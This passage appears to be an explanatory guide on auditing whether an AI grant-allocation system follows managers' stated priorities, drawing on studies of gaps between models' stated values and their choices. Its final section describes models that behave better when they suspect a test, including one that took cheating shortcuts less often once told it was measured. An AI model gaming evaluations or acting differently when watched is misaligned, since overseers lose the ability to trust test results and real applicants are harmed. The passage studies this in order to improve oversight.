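| What it does and what the criteria require | It treats a heating failure in January as routine, against a written clause |
| What the criteria require and what the managers want | The criteria let four cheap repairs outrank a failing beam, but the managers would fund the beam |

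A system can do well on one comparison and badly on another, as the grant system does when it puts off the beam without breaking a written rule. Most experiments on AI models compare what the models say with what they do. These experiments show how far to trust a model's account of its priorities, but they can't show whether the model follows a particular organisation's criteria.

### Stated principles and actual choices

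Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and then had them choose in specific situations. The situations varied one factor at a time, such as the decision-maker's role or gender. The deviation was

D = |share of choices that follow the principle in specific situations − share in general questions|

It averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

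In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that pay should depend on contribution. When a colleague who had contributed less wanted an equal bonus, the model attributed this to self-interest. But when the prompt put the model in the colleague's position, it answered that performance is hard to measure. In another example, the model preferred the more attractive partner for Peter and the richer one for Kate, although only the decision-maker's gender had changed. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender.

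However, some of the measured deviations are not contradictions. The general question in the Peter and Kate example is whether people put looks before money, so a model that answers yes is describing people, not committing to a principle. Nottingham, who has also studied such gaps, objects to having models play characters like Peter and to treating a forced choice between "he" and "she" as evidence of gender bias. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) adds that these choices have no consequences for the model. In its own experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose.

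In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet said they ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, care and privacy, with the rankings revealed by their choices. To get the stated rankings, they asked the models 1,200 questions about which of two values mattered more. To get the revealed rankings, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas from the AIRiskDilemmas collection. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has faked test results, but reporting it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and they turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess.

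Both models stated a low priority for privacy, 14th of 16, but it came first in their choices. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values, two unrelated rankings would give a result between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases. The study therefore found no sign that the stated rankings predicted the choices, but it didn't show that the models did the opposite of what they said.

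Claude's choices were fairly consistent. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.762 for its revealed rankings across five kinds of setting and 0.550 for its stated rankings across five wordings. But most actions served several values at once. If privacy often appeared on the same side as obeying the law, for example, Claude could have chosen that side in many dilemmas because it favored obeying the law, not privacy.

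*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and found that the result depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its rankings from the abstract questions and from the dilemmas was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they took sides too rarely to produce a reliable ranking.

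The figure of 0.7 isn't the true size of the relationship either, because it leaves out the abstract comparisons on which the model showed no firm preference. Those made up between 48% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model. For the grant programme, it makes sense to let the system answer "it depends" when someone asks about its priorities, but to make it choose in the tests, since it has to choose when the money runs short.

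Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking as a strict order and telling it to follow the higher value in any conflict. This rarely helped, and it made the Claude models less consistent with their stated rankings. They cite an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, where a similar method improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. A grant system with two or three attributes may respond better to an instruction that urgency counts twice as much as low cost, but the programme needs to estimate the weights again afterwards.

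Results can also change when new models appear. Bo, Mok and Anderson, in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. On a scale from 1 to 100, each model rated the human 5 to 31 points higher on average. The models then saw ten past predictions from each predictor and bet on either the human or the algorithm. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, but when the task was to predict students' results, for example, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time.

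Unlike the ratings, the bets came with track records, so a model could reasonably trust experts in general and still bet on a particular algorithm. But this can't explain why the models favoured algorithms when the two were equally good overall. When Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with six newer models, the average difference in trust had almost disappeared. The gap between statements and choices had slightly reversed, with the models now favouring algorithms more in their statements than in their bets, so a programme that had relied on the 2024 results would have corrected for the wrong bias.

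### Finding the cause

Before changing anything, the programme should find out why the system's ratio differs from the intended one.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Controlled tests confirm the log's ratio, but caseworkers who apply the same criteria come close to 2 | The system |
| Missing attribute | The ratio changes when the analysis includes another attribute | The analysis, and the system if the attribute shouldn't count |
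| Proxy | Decisions change with the proxy while the facts stay the same | The system, or the score in the log |
| Conflicting criteria | Caseworkers who apply the criteria blind also favour low cost, or split | The criteria |
| Unsettled intention | The managers' own choices imply different ratios | The stated intention |

Controlled tests such as the paired applications can confirm that the weights are wrong. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) used randomised candidate profiles for the same purpose. A skill far from the one required lowered the score by 0.7 points, and a closely related skill lowered it by 0.3. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) tested weights estimated from choices by removing attributes or making them equal. In a policy task, the attribute with 40% of the estimated weight had the largest effect, at 43% to 45%, but some of the less important attributes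 changed rank. The log is therefore reasonably reliable for identifying what matters most, but less reliable for ranking the rest.

Leaving an attribute out of the choice model can make the system's weights look wrong. Suppose the system prefers repairs that a contractor can finish this month, and cheap repairs are usually quicker. When the programme adds completion time to the model, the weight on low cost falls from 0.9 to 0.3, while the weight on urgency stays at 0.6. The ratio of urgency to low cost is then 2, as intended. The managers still have to decide whether speed should count, because the beam repair is delayed whether the system favours cheap repairs or quick ones.

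The log may not contain the missing influence. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes systems that look up similar past cases before deciding. The recorded outcomes of those cases shifted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approvals of new ones. If the grant system also retrieves past cases, the log needs to show which ones.

A *proxy* stands in for the attribute the managers care about. The system might judge urgency by how alarmed a letter sounds. To test this, the programme can rewrite some letters in a calmer tone, keep the facts the same and see whether the decisions change. The logged urgency scores used in the analysis can also be a proxy. If half the variation in these scores is random error, the estimated weight on urgency will be roughly half what it should be. Caseworkers could reveal this error by rescoring a sample after visiting the homes.

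Studies of human preferences show how much the choice of measure matters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the qualities people said they wanted in AI answers with the qualities of the answers they rated highly. The two were almost unrelated when the researchers measured the qualities with features of the text, but positively related when they used other participants' impressions. In Pan and colleagues' analysis of 2,707 comparisons, a rule applied to a person's own scores on each criterion contradicted that person's overall verdict 0.6% of the time, compared with 28.8% when it was applied to the average of other people's scores. The grant system could likewise have the right weights and still decide wrongly because its urgency scores differ from the ones the managers would give.

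If the criteria are the problem, capable people who follow them will make the same choices as the system. One page of the criteria might put urgent repairs first, while another requires staff to help as many households as possible. Retraining the system to follow one page would make it violate the other, so the managers should first decide which page takes priority.

### When the intention itself needs work

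Managers may have agreed on "twice as much" because it sounded sensible, without considering what it would mean for a beam and a gate. To check, each manager can choose separately between about 30 pairs of applications before seeing the system's results. The programme can then estimate the managers' ratio with the same choice model, pooling their answers for precision if they broadly agree. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) supports this approach. In that study, an AI agent predicted people's later choices better from their earlier choices than from their descriptions of what they wanted, and as few as two well-chosen examples could be as useful as a description.

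If one manager consistently funds the beam and another the four cheap repairs, an average of their ratios would match neither manager's priorities. They need to settle the disagreement, or agree on a range of ratios and send any case the range doesn't decide to a person.

Past decisions are a poor substitute for this discussion. Weller and Barkett also examined historical German credit decisions, in which sex and marital status counted about as much as housing or property. A model that matched those decisions perfectly could have reproduced discrimination. When the researchers described the bank's policy to five models, the models gave more weight to legitimate factors such as the state of the applicant's checking account, but not to sex or foreign-worker status. This may reflect training against discrimination, or the models may have been bad at the task, since they were right only 44% to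 54% of the time before they saw the policy and remained near chance afterwards.

Managers can also change their stated intention after seeing the log. They may have a legitimate reason, such as not having realised how many households the money for one beam could help. But revising the intention is also the easiest way to close a gap, so they should record the original ratio, the new one and their reasons, and be willing to explain the change to the family under the beam.

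### If the system recognises the tests

All the controlled tests depend on the system treating test applications like real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models often suspect they are being tested. If the grant system funds urgent repairs only when it suspects a test, its test results will match the intended priorities while real applicants with urgent repairs keep waiting.

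A test can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in comparable situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved them substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. A grant system that assumed the paired applications were testing thrift might therefore favour low cost more than it does in real work.

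A quick experiment by the forum writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that some newer models do respond to the mere mention of a test. In a task that invited cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the writer added one sentence about measuring behaviour. For its predecessor, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The writer calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task, but it is a reason not to assume that Hsu and Arnesen's result holds for every model.

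Logs of real decisions help because they record what the system did when actual households were waiting. But reviewers can't use them to separate the effects of urgency and cost when the two are correlated, and some conflicts, such as a dangerous fault that is also very expensive, may be too rare to analyse. A system that is quick to classify cases as tests might even misclassify a real application. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to find failures.

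The grant programme can use its paired tests to predict the choices in its logs. Suppose the tests imply weights of 1.0 for urgency and 0.5 for low cost, exactly as intended. When one repair is a step more urgent and the other a step cheaper, the system should fund the more urgent one about 62% of the time. If the log contains 100 such choices and the system funded the more urgent repair in only 43, chance is an unlikely explanation. The programme should look for what distinguishes the test applications from real ones, and rely on the log until it finds the difference.
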